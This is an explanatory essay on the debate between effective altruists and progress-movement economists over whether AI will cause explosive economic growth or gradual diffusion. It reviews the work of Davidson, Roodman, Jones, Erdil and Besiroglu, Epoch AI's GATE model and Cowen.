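# Explosive growth or gradual diffusion: the dispute over AI's economic impact and what it explains about alarm over AI

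## The two communities and the arithmetic of growth

Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much artificial intelligence (AI) will speed up economic growth. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. Some researchers, most of them in the effective altruism movement or working with money from its funders, think that advanced AI could raise the rate about tenfold, to 30% a year, a rate they call explosive growth. Others expect gradual diffusion. They think firms, laws and physical systems change slowly even when a technology improves fast, so AI's effects will arrive over decades and add between a fraction of a percentage point and a few points to yearly growth. Economists from the progress movement are among the best-known defenders of this view.

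The two movements also differ in their alarm about AI, meaning how likely they think a catastrophe is and how urgently they call for action. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, many effective altruists have warned of human extinction, while most progress writers have been calmer. Would the two movements still disagree about the danger if they agreed on how fast AI will change the economy?

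### Effective altruism

Effective altruism (EA) took shape in the late 2000s, when several groups with different interests came into contact. Some wanted charities that could show results and gathered around GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Others worried about future technologies, especially superintelligent machines. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, with Ord's wife Bernadette Young, founded Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Two years later, that group and 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, needed a name for their umbrella organisation. They voted for "Centre for Effective Altruism", and the movement took its name from the organisation.

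Much of effective altruism's ethics goes back to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that a stranger's need matters just as much when the stranger is ten thousand miles away. Effective altruists count everyone's well-being equally and then compare causes, usually by asking how large a problem is, how much money already goes to it and how much more money would help. Many also give equal weight to people not yet born, a view called longtermism. Because far more people may live in the future than are alive now, longtermists tend to focus on preventing existential risks, which are events that would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The usual examples are engineered pandemics and AI that escapes human control.

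The movement's largest donors have been Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former journalist. Their foundation, Good Ventures, began a partnership with GiveWell that grew into a grant-making organisation called Open Philanthropy. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) said that the couple had donated over $4 billion through it by then, and that it had begun working on AI safety in 2015. It published its research on growth under the old name. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, was also briefly a major donor to the movement, until his exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

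### The progress movement

The progress movement is about ten years younger. It dates from July 2019, when Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, and Patrick Collison, the billionaire co-founder of the payments company Stripe, published *We need a new science of progress* in *The Atlantic* (Cowen and Collison, 2019). They defined progress as "the combination of economic, technological, scientific, cultural, and organizational advancement" that has raised living standards over the past two centuries. They complained that no broad movement existed to understand it or speed it up, and proposed a discipline of "Progress Studies". The economist Diane Coyle (2019) described a "flurry of righteous indignation" among academics, much of it from people who pointed to the vast research that already existed. Cowen protested on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that the essay discusses its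 forerunners in at least nine paragraphs.

Institutions followed quickly. Jason Crawford, a technology entrepreneur, began working full-time on his blog, The Roots of Progress, and turned it into a nonprofit in 2021. The magazine *Works in Progress* started in 2020 and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, in 2021. The movement now has a yearly conference in Berkeley. The Roots of Progress Institute announced *Progress Conference 2026* as an invitation-only event for about 400 guests.

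These people fear stagnation. Cowen gave the worry its name in his 2011 book *The Great Stagnation*, which argues that advances in computing have hidden a slowdown in discovery and invention elsewhere since the 1970s. Spending on research and the number of scientists have risen, yet breakthroughs have become rarer by some measures, though other researchers dispute those measures. The movement mostly wants to remove obstacles. It favours looser zoning rules so that cities can build housing, quicker permits for power plants, and science funding with less paperwork and more risk-taking.

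Stripe bought *Works in Progress* in 2022, and Collison has given money himself, but a good part of the progress movement's funding comes from the same source as effective altruism's. Open Philanthropy was a founding donor of the Institute for Progress and supported Roots of Progress in its early days, according to its *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025). The new fund was to spend at least $120 million over three years on growth and scientific progress, and $60 million of that came from Good Ventures. The EA Forum's *The Roots of Progress* also lists the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA fund, among Crawford's early backers. Because the two movements share some donors, we can't assume that each simply believes what its donors believe.

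### Why a charitable funder studied growth

Open Philanthropy became interested in economic growth while deciding which causes to prioritize. Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, wanted to judge how much a given cause could matter by asking whether anything in it could compare with the most significant developments in history. He thought that most causes would fail this test but that AI might pass. Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. It also gave more concrete tests, of which an AI system had to pass only one. The economic test was whether AI could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs in 2016 or over half of the world's wages. Another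 test concerned AI that could do the whole job of human scientists, and a third covered technologies such as surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He wrote that AI risk would probably still have been one of the organisation's focus areas without this belief, but that the belief was important to ranking it as high as he planned to. This is early evidence, from the person directing the money, that an expectation of upheaval fed the alarm. The evidence is partial because he would probably have kept the cause anyway, and the upheaval he had in mind did not have to show up first in economic output.

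*Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* notes that some writers use "transformative" for change on the scale of a general-purpose technology, while others mean change on the scale of the industrial revolution. A general-purpose technology is an invention, such as electricity or the internal combustion engine, that spreads through the whole economy and prompts further inventions. Open Philanthropy meant change on the scale of the industrial revolution, but readers kept taking "transformative AI" to mean something smaller. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. The jump that followed the first industrial revolution was far larger than any other change, including those that came with the Black Death, the two world wars and the later waves of industrial technology. The distinction matters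 for growth because a general-purpose technology may sustain growth at 2% without accelerating it. Electricity remade factories and homes, yet output per person in the richest countries has grown at a fairly constant rate since 1900.

To see whether a larger change was plausible, the organisation's researchers turned to economic history and growth theory. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, studied world output since 10,000 BCE, and Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, asked whether AI could make it grow ten times faster. By then their colleague Ajeya Cotra had quantified Karnofsky's historical comparison. She counted AI as transformative if it drove world output to grow by 20–30% a year, and thought this about 50% likely by 2050 and 80% likely by 2100. Davidson acknowledged that these were very high probabilities for an extraordinary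 event, and used his report to check them. Strong economic reasons to expect growth of 3% a year until 2100 would have ruled out her forecast, but he concluded there were none. This mattered in practice because the larger and sooner AI's effect on society, the stronger the case for spending on its risks ahead of other causes.

### What the growth rates mean

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year, and gross world product (GWP) is the same total for the world. GWP equals population multiplied by average income, so it can double because the population doubles, because average income doubles, or through a mix of both. Output per person adjusts for population, so it tracks living standards more closely.

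Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If a firm adds 10% more workers and 10% more machines and produces 10% more, its TFP has not changed. If it produces 20% more, its TFP has risen by about 9% because of something other than the extra inputs, such as a better method.

Growth compounds, so small differences in the yearly rate become large differences in the size of the economy over time. An economy that grows at a yearly rate $g$ doubles in $\ln 2 / \ln(1+g)$ years.

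| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 15 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 |
| 3% | 23 | 1.6 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 15 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 |

A country whose output per person grows by 4.7% a year is twice as rich after 15 years, and one growing at 16.6% is ten times as rich. Poor countries have managed the slower rate while catching up with richer ones, but no large economy at the technological frontier has come near the faster one.

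Davidson illustrates 30% annual growth by speeding up familiar history tenfold. Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to electrify, which would have taken seven years at that pace. Getting from the first commercial mobile phone, which cost about $10,000 in 1983, to 3.5 billion smartphone users would have taken four years. Tenfold is a slight overstatement because, with compounding, a year of growth at 30% equals a little under nine years at 3%. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, calculates that even at 20% a year, children would grow up to be about 500 times richer than their parents, compared with about twice as rich at 2%.

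Even the slower forecasts imply large economic gains. Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) uses a figure of 1.3 extra percentage points of growth a year, the top of a range from the OECD, the rich countries' economic research body. American GDP is about $32 trillion, so this would add $416 billion in the first year. If growth were 3.3% instead of 2% for ten years, the economy would end up about 13% larger than it would otherwise have been. Growth of 30% would add $9.6 trillion in the first year.

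Comparisons of forecasts can mislead because some forecasts give a yearly rate and others a total. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, compare the economist Daron Acemoglu's expectation that AI will add less than 2% to American GDP over ten years with the claim that world output could grow by more than 30% in one year. Acemoglu's figure comes to less than 0.2 percentage points a year, so the two ends of the debate are more than a hundredfold apart.

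### How the difference looked in 2021

Before ChatGPT, members of the two movements had tried to work out what divided them, mostly on the Effective Altruism Forum in the summer of 2021. Both thought the industrial revolution had improved human well-being enormously and that most people undervalue it. Longtermists would also count the Manhattan Project and the hydrogen bomb as turning points, because they first gave humanity the means to destroy itself. The progress side feared that growth would gradually stop, while longtermists feared that it would end in a catastrophe.

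In *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies*, Crawford (2021) pictured humanity in a car on a highway. Both sides want to make the trip quickly, provided the car doesn't crash. The existential-risk (XR) side thinks the car is out of control and wants a better grip on the wheel before anyone accelerates. The progress side thinks the car is already slowing down and wants to regain speed, and considers better steering secondary. Crawford suspected that many longtermists regarded technological progress as bad until proven safe, and he asked whether they would make any sacrifice, however large, for a small reduction in risk.

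Most of those who replied denied both charges. They said general progress was fine, but other work had better prospects of affecting the future. One commenter reworked the metaphor, comparing progress people to holiday drivers who have little time and want to see the sights, and longtermists to people moving house for good, for whom arriving at all matters far more than arriving soon. That is a difference in values, and it would remain even if the two sides fully agreed about growth. Another commenter relied on a forecast, arguing that if AI with human-level abilities across the board was likely this century, growth would return to its old accelerating path, only more explosively, and long stagnation would be much less likely than other disasters. He added that work on AI and biological risks looked better than the progress agenda even if one counted only the benefits to people alive today.

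*The Crux*, an undated reply to Crawford from within the progress movement, takes this second line further. It argues that the movement "only truly makes sense" if artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual task that a person can, is not coming soon. Otherwise there is little point in trying to raise growth from 2% to 3%, because AGI will either swamp the gain or, if it goes wrong, make it irrelevant. The essay calls this perhaps the most fundamental practical disagreement between the movements, and one they had hardly debated. But it also warns against seeing a grand philosophical clash, and attributes much of the difference to mood and emphasis. Cowen, for example, cut passages on existential risk from drafts of his book *Stubborn Attachments* because he had come to think growth was the more underrated subject.

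Other people also fit the two camps poorly. Matt Clancy started a newsletter on innovation that Collison lists among the responses to the 2019 essay. Open Philanthropy's *Matt Clancy* records that he joined the organisation in November 2022 while remaining a senior fellow at the Institute for Progress. He later ran the Abundance and Growth Fund on an interim basis. Throughout his time at Open Philanthropy, he doubted explosive growth, even though the organisation had published the main report in its favour. Acemoglu, whose forecast is among the lowest, belongs to neither movement, and nor do many of the economists who expect slow growth. Membership is therefore an unreliable guide to a person's forecast. To find out whether beliefs about growth drive alarm about AI, one has to look at individual forecasts and at whether people who predict the same growth also see the same danger.

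## The case for explosive growth

Most people who expect explosive growth rely on a single mechanism, a feedback loop between ideas and output. They think that this loop ran for thousands of years, that it broke in the late nineteenth century, and that AI could restore it.

### People, ideas and output

For most of history, extra output went mainly into feeding more people. When farmers learned to get more from a field, more of their children survived, and incomes stayed close to subsistence. A larger population was more likely to produce useful ideas, which raised output and fed still more people. In growth theory terms, population was an accumulable input because higher output increased it.

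Ideas differ from the other inputs in the loop because any number of people can use one at the same time. Two farmers can both copy the same plough design, even though they can't use the same plough at once. If the world doubles its workers and machines but learns nothing new, it can duplicate every workshop, so output doubles. If it also doubles its level of technology, every workshop makes twice as much and output quadruples. Roodman extends this example to a second generation, in which the quadrupled output pays for four times as much investment, each input triples, and output rises ninefold, to 36 times its original level. Under ordinary compound growth, output would only have quadrupled again in the second generation.

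The full version of Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), cites a test of the theory by the economist Michael Kremer. Kremer compared five regions that had been isolated from one another since about 10,000 BCE: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500 CE, their levels of technology ranked in the same order as their original populations. The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 120, but five cases are too few to separate the effect of population from the other advantages of a large landmass.

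The loop broke around 1880 in the countries that were getting rich. People there began to have fewer children as incomes rose, which demographers call the demographic transition. Extra output now made people richer and better educated but no longer increased the population. Growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating soon afterwards, about when the theory predicts it would.

AI that could do human work would let the supply of labour grow with output again. A company could use its profits to buy more chips and run more AI workers on them, whereas it can't use them to increase the human population. Davidson imagines Google announcing robots that can do any human job for less than a person costs. Higher output would fund more robots, some of which would do research, and their ideas would raise output further. Critics say that forecasts like this assume "this time is different". Davidson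 agrees in one sense, since AI research would have to pay off far better than past research has. But he also thinks AI would restore an older pattern, because the supply of labour grew with output for most of history.

### The equation

Let $Y$ be world output. In ordinary compound growth, the amount added each year is proportional to $Y$. With the loop running, it rises more than proportionally:

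$$\frac{dY}{dt} = aY^{1+\varepsilon}$$

Here $a$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ measures the strength of the feedback. Dividing both sides by $Y$ gives the growth rate, $g = aY^{\varepsilon}$. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, growth stays the same however large the economy becomes. If it is above zero, a larger economy grows faster. Starting from a growth rate of $g_0$, the rate after $t$ years is

$$g(t) = \frac{g_0}{1-\varepsilon g_0 t}$$

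The denominator shrinks steadily and reaches zero at $t = 1/(\varepsilon g_0)$, when growth and output both become infinite. With $g_0$ at 3% and $\varepsilon$ at 0.5, that takes about 67 years.

| Years from the start | Growth rate at that moment | Output (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1 |
| 33 | 6% | 4 |
| 60 | 30% | 100 |
| 66 | 300% | 10,000 |
| 67 | infinite | infinite |

One reason for choosing 0.5 is theoretical. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) shows that if doubling every input multiplies output by $2^d$, then $\varepsilon = 1 - 1/d$. In Roodman's example, doubling every input quadruples output, so $d$ is 2 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. The other reason is empirical. In a comment on Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* (2020), Roodman reported an estimate of about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BCE. He added that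 the exact value matters less than whether it is above zero, because any positive value eventually leads to infinity.

Nobody in this debate expects infinite output. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and projected that it would become infinite in November 2026. The population growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since fallen by about half. Roodman interprets an infinity as a sign that a model is no longer accurate because something it could once leave out has begun to matter. That might be the supply of energy or the time people need to adopt an invention, which the equation treats as zero. Davidson adds that in some models the growth rate rises without limit but output never becomes infinite.

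The argument depends on how far up the curve the economy gets before some limit stops it. In the table, growth reaches 30% when output is a hundred times its starting level, and the absurd numbers all come in the last few years. The 67 years would also begin only once AI had closed the loop, because the equation doesn't apply while people supply the labour.

### Twelve thousand years of data

Roodman wanted to know whether economic history looks like this. His data begin in 10,000 BCE with a gross world product of $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is an estimated 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. They end in 2019 at about $74 trillion. Until 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so the early part of the series mostly tracks population.

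Earlier researchers had drawn a smooth curve through such numbers. Roodman used the mathematics that financial economists developed for pricing stock options, which lets chance events at one moment affect everything that follows. This let him simulate thousands of alternative histories from the same starting point. In one of them growth explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it still hasn't exploded by 5000 CE. Actual history mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, a good fit for a model with so few parameters.

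Starting from 2019, the median simulation reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The fitted model made the explosion almost certain by 2100, though Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make it merely possible. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026), his technical paper, still gives 2047. In it, he contrasts this result with the ordinary expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less as population levels off and poor countries finish catching up.

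The model fits worst in the periods that matter most, the industrial revolution and the decades since 1990. When Roodman gave it only the data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its predictions, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also unexpectedly high. The industrial revolution was therefore more abrupt than a smooth acceleration would produce. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. According to Davidson, models of this kind typically imply that the world economy should already be growing at about 7% a year. He built a version that starts from the actual rate, which predicts explosive growth about 40 years later.

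The ancient figures are also close to guesswork. Garfinkel questioned whether growth had accelerated smoothly, and collected archaeological evidence that farming brought separate jumps in different regions. Roodman replied that he was open to this, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all the jumps are over. But he didn't think a history of jumps was necessarily reassuring. The economist Robin Hanson had described the past as a series of separate growth eras, each far faster than the last, and extrapolated to a next era in which the economy doubles within weeks.

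The historical fit is weak support for any particular date. According to the theory, the loop stopped running in about 1880, so projecting the curve from 2019 requires assuming that something has restarted it. The fit does make it harder to assume that growth must stay at 2% or 3%, since that rate is recent.

### Davidson's report

Davidson asked how likely it was that world economic growth would pass 30% a year by 2100. He began with the models economists use for projections to the end of the century. Most of them take the growth of technology and population as inputs, often by assuming a trend, so they can't be used to judge whether the trend will last. Models meant to explain technological progress usually produce steady exponential growth only if some parameter has exactly the right value. The growth rate keeps rising if the parameter is slightly higher and falls toward zero if it is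 slightly lower.

Davidson favored the semi-endogenous growth model as an explanation, giving it a probability of about 75%. In this model new ideas raise output but become harder to find, so steady growth needs an ever larger number of researchers. The number of researchers grew in the twentieth century because population and spending on research both rose. The United Nations expects population growth to slow greatly this century, and income growth should slow with it. Davidson therefore forecast that without advanced AI, growth would fall below its past trend. He shares this fear of stagnation with the progress movement.

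The same model produces explosive growth once machines can replace workers. Davidson made this change in a range of standard models and found the same result in most of them for plausible parameter values. The models differ in what AI must be able to do. In some, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour only has to be above 1, so that enough machines, perhaps a very large number, could replace any worker. In others, a single burst of automation raises growth only for a while, and growth keeps accelerating only if new tasks are continually automated. He concluded that AI would have to speed up the automation of a very wide range of work, including research and the installation of new technology.

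Davidson put the probability of sufficiently advanced AI arriving in time for explosive growth this century at more than 30%, and the probability that it would then cause such growth at more than one third. Multiplying these gives a probability of more than 10% for explosive growth this century. This is a lower bound, and elsewhere in the report he estimates the probability at about 30%. Economists were far more sceptical. In the largest survey he could find, every expert was 90% sure that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. Davidson noted that the survey hadn't mentioned AI or the longer history of acceleration.

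Davidson's conclusion could be wrong for several reasons. AI might never do some essential task, perhaps because people want a human to do it, and that task could then limit growth across the economy. Regulation, mining, slow physical experiments or people's need for time to adjust might also keep growth below 30%. Davidson thought it less than 50% likely that any such bottleneck would be decisive, but admitted that he had "spent very little time thinking about this issue". This is a serious gap, because the gradual-diffusion side bases most of its case on these delays.

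The lack of early signs also troubled Davidson. Before the industrial revolution showed up in national output, manufacturing was already growing much faster than the rest of the economy. The economist William Nordhaus ran seven tests for a coming acceleration on American data up to 2014. Five showed no movement towards one, and the other two showed movement so slow that the acceleration would not arrive until around 2100. Davidson therefore lowered his probability of explosive growth before 2040, but hardly changed it for the second half of the century.

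### Benjamin Jones's review

Open Philanthropy asked outside economists to review the report. One was Benjamin Jones, who had written an influential paper on AI and growth with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones. In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"* he praised the report's clarity and balance. He declined to give a probability but called 30% growth "very unlikely".

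Jones first objected to Davidson's use of history. Davidson had argued that because growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3% a year, it might do so again. Jones pointed out that this ratio depends heavily on an ancient growth rate that nobody knows. If the early rate was 0.03%, growth rose a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the increase was infinite. It is much safer to say that growth once rose by about three percentage points, and nothing in history resembles the 27-point rise needed to reach 30%. Jones also noted that at 30% a year, people would be about a thousand times richer after 25 years, while average American income today is only about a hundred times what a person needs to avoid starving.

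Davidson accepted in his reply that the ratio was fragile. But he imagined two economists in 1600 discussing whether growth could ever reach 3%. One calls it absurd because the economy would have to double every 25 years, yet growth did later reach 3%. Davidson argued only that seeming strange isn't enough to rule out 30% growth.

Davidson then looked for ways the economy could grow quickly without rebuilding the world's infrastructure. If everyone consumed as much as people who now spend $1 million a year, average income would rise about a hundredfold, and reaching that level in 18 years would mean growth of 30% a year. AI experts in medicine, law or engineering could also help without new roads or airports. Jones replied that the first suggestion was about poor countries catching up. Many of them don't use existing technology because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and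 he saw no explanation of how AI would fix these problems. Davidson answered that a lack of skilled labour also keeps countries poor, and AI could supply that directly.

Jones worried more about what AI can't speed up. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine, yet agriculture has shrunk from about half of the economy to a couple of per cent because food became cheap. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them wouldn't get anyone across town faster. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson concluded that output would quadruple in the same case. They seem to have made different assumptions about how easily plentiful tasks make up for scarce ones. Growth at 30% a year would use up a 50% gain in about a year and a half, and a fourfold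 gain in a little over five years.

By the end, the two had moved somewhat closer. Jones said that 30% growth seemed more plausible to him for a limited period, such as a decade, than as a sustained rate, which would make people 250 billion times richer over a century. Davidson agreed that such growth became less plausible the longer it lasted. He suggested that output might keep growing at that rate for longer if it included what AI systems themselves consumed. That measure would be very different from the living standards that most growth forecasts describe.

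### Three arguments and nine objections

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, both of the research group Epoch AI, reexamined the debate in 2023 with support from Open Philanthropy. They tried to quantify each argument and gave three reasons to expect explosive growth from AI that can do most human work.

The first is the loop itself, with allowance for ideas becoming harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu write $r$ for the returns to research and $\beta$ for the returns to scale on all the physical inputs that investment can increase. Growth accelerates if

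$$r + \beta > 1$$

An influential study of American productivity implies that $r$ is about 0.32, so $\beta$ has to exceed 0.68 for growth to accelerate. Today only capital can be accumulated, and it has a weight of about 0.3 in these calculations, so $r + \beta$ is about 0.62 and growth doesn't accelerate. If AI makes it possible to accumulate labour too, $\beta$ rises to about 1 and the sum to about 1.32. The sum would still exceed 1 even if land or other fixed inputs took away a good part of that gain.

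In their second argument, growth comes from adding AI workers, without any new ideas. If AI workers are cheap enough, investors can keep buying more, and the workforce grows as fast as factories can make the hardware. They divided a guess at the human brain's computing power by the computing power that a dollar buys, and got about $15,000 for the equivalent of one worker. At that price, an economy that saved 20% of its output, as many Western countries have, could grow by 30% a year. But the estimate leaves out the cost of robot bodies, and its figure for the brain's computing power is very uncertain. If that figure is ten times too low, each AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. They expected falling hardware prices to solve this within a decade or so.

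The third argument is that AI could produce a large one-off gain in output. If AI took over 90% of tasks and people moved to the rest, output could rise a hundredfold under assumptions the authors consider plausible. A rise that large within a decade or two would count as explosive growth even if output then stopped growing. The authors thought this was the weakest of the three arguments. It treats AI as infinitely productive at the tasks it takes over, whereas they estimated that all the world's computers in 2023 could have run perhaps 100 million simulated workers.

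They then considered nine objections, and estimated for each one the probability that it would prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Probability | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | 10–33% | Restraint would have to be worldwide and last for decades |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | 10–33% | The economy has room to grow about a hundredfold |
| Automation comes too slowly | 10–33% | Delays beyond 30 to 40 years look implausible |
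| AI is too unreliable or unsafe to use widely | 10–33% | It would have to keep AI out of a large share of work |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% | Past errors show no consistent bias |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% | Cheap AI workers could be enough |
| People prefer goods and services from humans | 1–10% | The preference would have to cover much of the economy |
| Earlier inventions didn't raise growth | 1–10% | None of them could replace labour in general |
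| Physical laws set limits | 1–10% | The economy is still very far from them |

On regulation, they compared AI more to nuclear weapons, which spread despite treaties, than to nuclear power, which governments have restrained quite effectively. They also noted that Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s, but smugglers got both out. The fourth objection is that growth would be slower if people couldn't control AI, because companies wouldn't want to use such systems. Effective altruists worry about the same problem.

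If the nine objections were independent, these ranges would leave explosive growth with a probability between about 9% and 57%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections overlap. If many capable AI systems working together turn out to be very good at solving problems, they will get around several obstacles at once. So the probability that no objection succeeds should be higher than multiplication gives. Erdil and Besiroglu rate explosive growth "about as likely as not" (33% to 66% on their scale) if AI capable of most human work arrives this century. They consider anything below 20% unreasonably low.

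The review shows which assumptions matter, but its probabilities are the authors' own judgements, and the ranges are wide. Someone who gave each objection a probability near the top of its range could accept nearly all of the analysis and still think explosive growth unlikely.

### Epoch AI's simulation

In March 2025 Epoch AI released the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, an attempt to combine the engineering of AI with standard growth economics. *GATE* (2025) describes the model, and anyone can change its assumptions and rerun it on a website.

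The model has three parts. In the first, money buys chips and pays for research into better chips and software. Together these determine "effective compute", the amount of computation available after adjusting for better algorithms. The second part converts compute into work. Training larger AI systems increases the share of tasks that AI can do, and each tenfold increase in compute adds the same share until AI can do everything. The remaining compute runs "digital workers" on those tasks. The third part is a conventional economy:

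$$Y = A\,T^{1-\alpha-\mu}K^{\alpha}F^{\mu}$$

$K$ is ordinary capital, $F$ is anything in fixed supply, such as land, and $T$ combines all the tasks that people and digital workers do. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\mu$ set the weight of capital and of the fixed inputs. An imaginary planner decides how much output to consume and invest to maximise people's well-being over time. More output pays for more compute, which adds digital workers. Total factor productivity, $A$, stays constant, so AI speeds up growth only by adding labour. The model is cautious in this respect, because it leaves out any ideas AI might contribute outside computing.

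Potlogea and Ho, who worked on GATE, reported that growth in the model could pass 20% a year when AI could do only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year at somewhere between 50% and 70%. They had expected the remaining human tasks to slow the economy much more. GATE's default settings gave growth of 23% in 2027, which they called far too aggressive to be plausible.

They added three obstacles to see what would slow growth in the model. Companies captured only part of the benefit of their research, investors saw a 50% chance that AI would never be able to do more than 30% of tasks, and workers who lost a job to AI could never move to another kind of work. With all three in place, growth was 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it still became explosive around full automation.

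Much of this follows from how the model is built. It assumes that enough compute will eventually automate every task, including manual ones, and that no new kinds of human work will appear. It also places all tasks on a single scale of difficulty. In the default version, the planner knows exactly how much compute full automation will take, and displaced workers move to new tasks without friction. *GATE* acknowledges most of these simplifications. Because of them, the model can show what cheap and general AI labour would do to an economy, but not how likely such labour is. It also does not independently confirm Davidson or Erdil and Besiroglu, since all of them get their result by making labour accumulable.

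According to GATE, the best amount for the world to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of gross world product and fifty times the $500 billion announced for OpenAI's Stargate project. The figure is so high because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so bringing full automation forward even slightly would be worth an enormous sum. Assuming that investors are cautious lowers it only to about 15% of world output. Potlogea and Ho took the gap between the model's figure and actual investment as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they admitted that they couldn't fully explain it and that investors might know something the model leaves out. The second explanation deserves a good deal of weight, because people with their own money at stake were acting as if the returns the model predicts weren't available.

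Some AI researchers found GATE too conservative, because it can't represent AI rapidly improving its own software while the rest of the economy stays much the same. Sceptics objected that it leaves out robotics, market power and the time a technology takes to spread through the economy. Potlogea and Ho accepted that these concerns were valid, and concluded only that nobody should be highly confident either way. They were still puzzled by economists who are sure explosive growth won't happen. But many of those economists base their confidence on slow diffusion, which GATE doesn't model, so its results can't show that they are wrong.

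## The case for gradual diffusion

Tyler Cowen is about as optimistic about AI models as the people who build them, but he expects AI to add only half a percentage point to yearly growth because he thinks the rest of the economy will be slow to adopt it. Most economists who expect gradual diffusion make a version of this argument, though their estimates differ more than tenfold.

### Cowen's half a point

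In Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (August 2023), Cowen guessed that advanced AI would raise American growth by a quarter to half a percentage point a year, and he stressed the word "guess". Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, settled on half a point and explained why at length. He kept that estimate in January 2026 but thought a full point was possible, according to an interview summary, TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2026). In a keynote that May, he predicted that growth would rise from about 2% to about 2.5%, according to a description in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). His forecast hardly changed over those three years, although AI models improved enormously. That is at least consistent with his view that model quality isn't what limits growth.

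An extra half a percentage point of annual growth adds up. Cowen calculated that an American income of $80,000 would reach about $215,000 after 50 years of 2% growth and about $275,000 after 50 years of 2.5% growth. He sees nothing on the horizon that is likely to raise growth more than AI.

Cowen's first argument relies on cost disease. Playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did two centuries ago. Musicians' pay has risen anyway, because they could otherwise take jobs in industries where each worker now produces more, so concerts have become expensive compared with manufactured goods. People therefore spend a growing share of their income on whatever improves slowly. Cowen thinks that much of American GDP already comes from inefficient organisations that governments run or subsidise, such as universities, and that these won't adopt AI quickly or use it well.

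Cowen also expects human limits to matter more as AI gets better. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new drugs will depend on how fast the American regulator approves them. Delays could get worse if AI floods the clinical trial system with hypotheses to test. Other limits, such as the supply of energy or employees who hate AI, have nothing to do with regulation.

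Economists call an extreme case of this an O-ring model, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Suppose that making a product takes ten steps and that a mistake in any of them ruins it. If people get each step right 90% of the time, about 35% of the products will work. If AI does nine of the steps perfectly and a person does the tenth, 90% will work. A better AI model would not raise that figure, because all the remaining mistakes are human. Cowen expects people to become the weakest members of most teams that include AI, so that much of the intelligence of later models goes to waste. The argument doesn't apply where AI can do the tenth step too, and people who expect explosive growth assume that it can.

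Cowen doubts any forecast of growth far from 2% a year because of the historical record. A graph in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) shows that average American income has grown at close to that rate since 1870, even as electricity, cars and computers arrived. British growth was slow by the standards of this debate even during the Industrial Revolution. It was about 0.6% a year from 1760 to 1780 and averaged about 2.4% in its best period, from 1831 to 1873. Cowen thinks growth depends on steps that can't be skipped. For example, a profitable steel factory might need a railway nearby, and building the railway requires people to agree on the width of the track.

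Cowen admits that he can't explain why growth has been so steady. This weakens the argument, because without knowing what kept growth near 2%, nobody can be sure that AI will leave the cause in place. Erdil and Besiroglu answered that no earlier invention could replace human labour in general.

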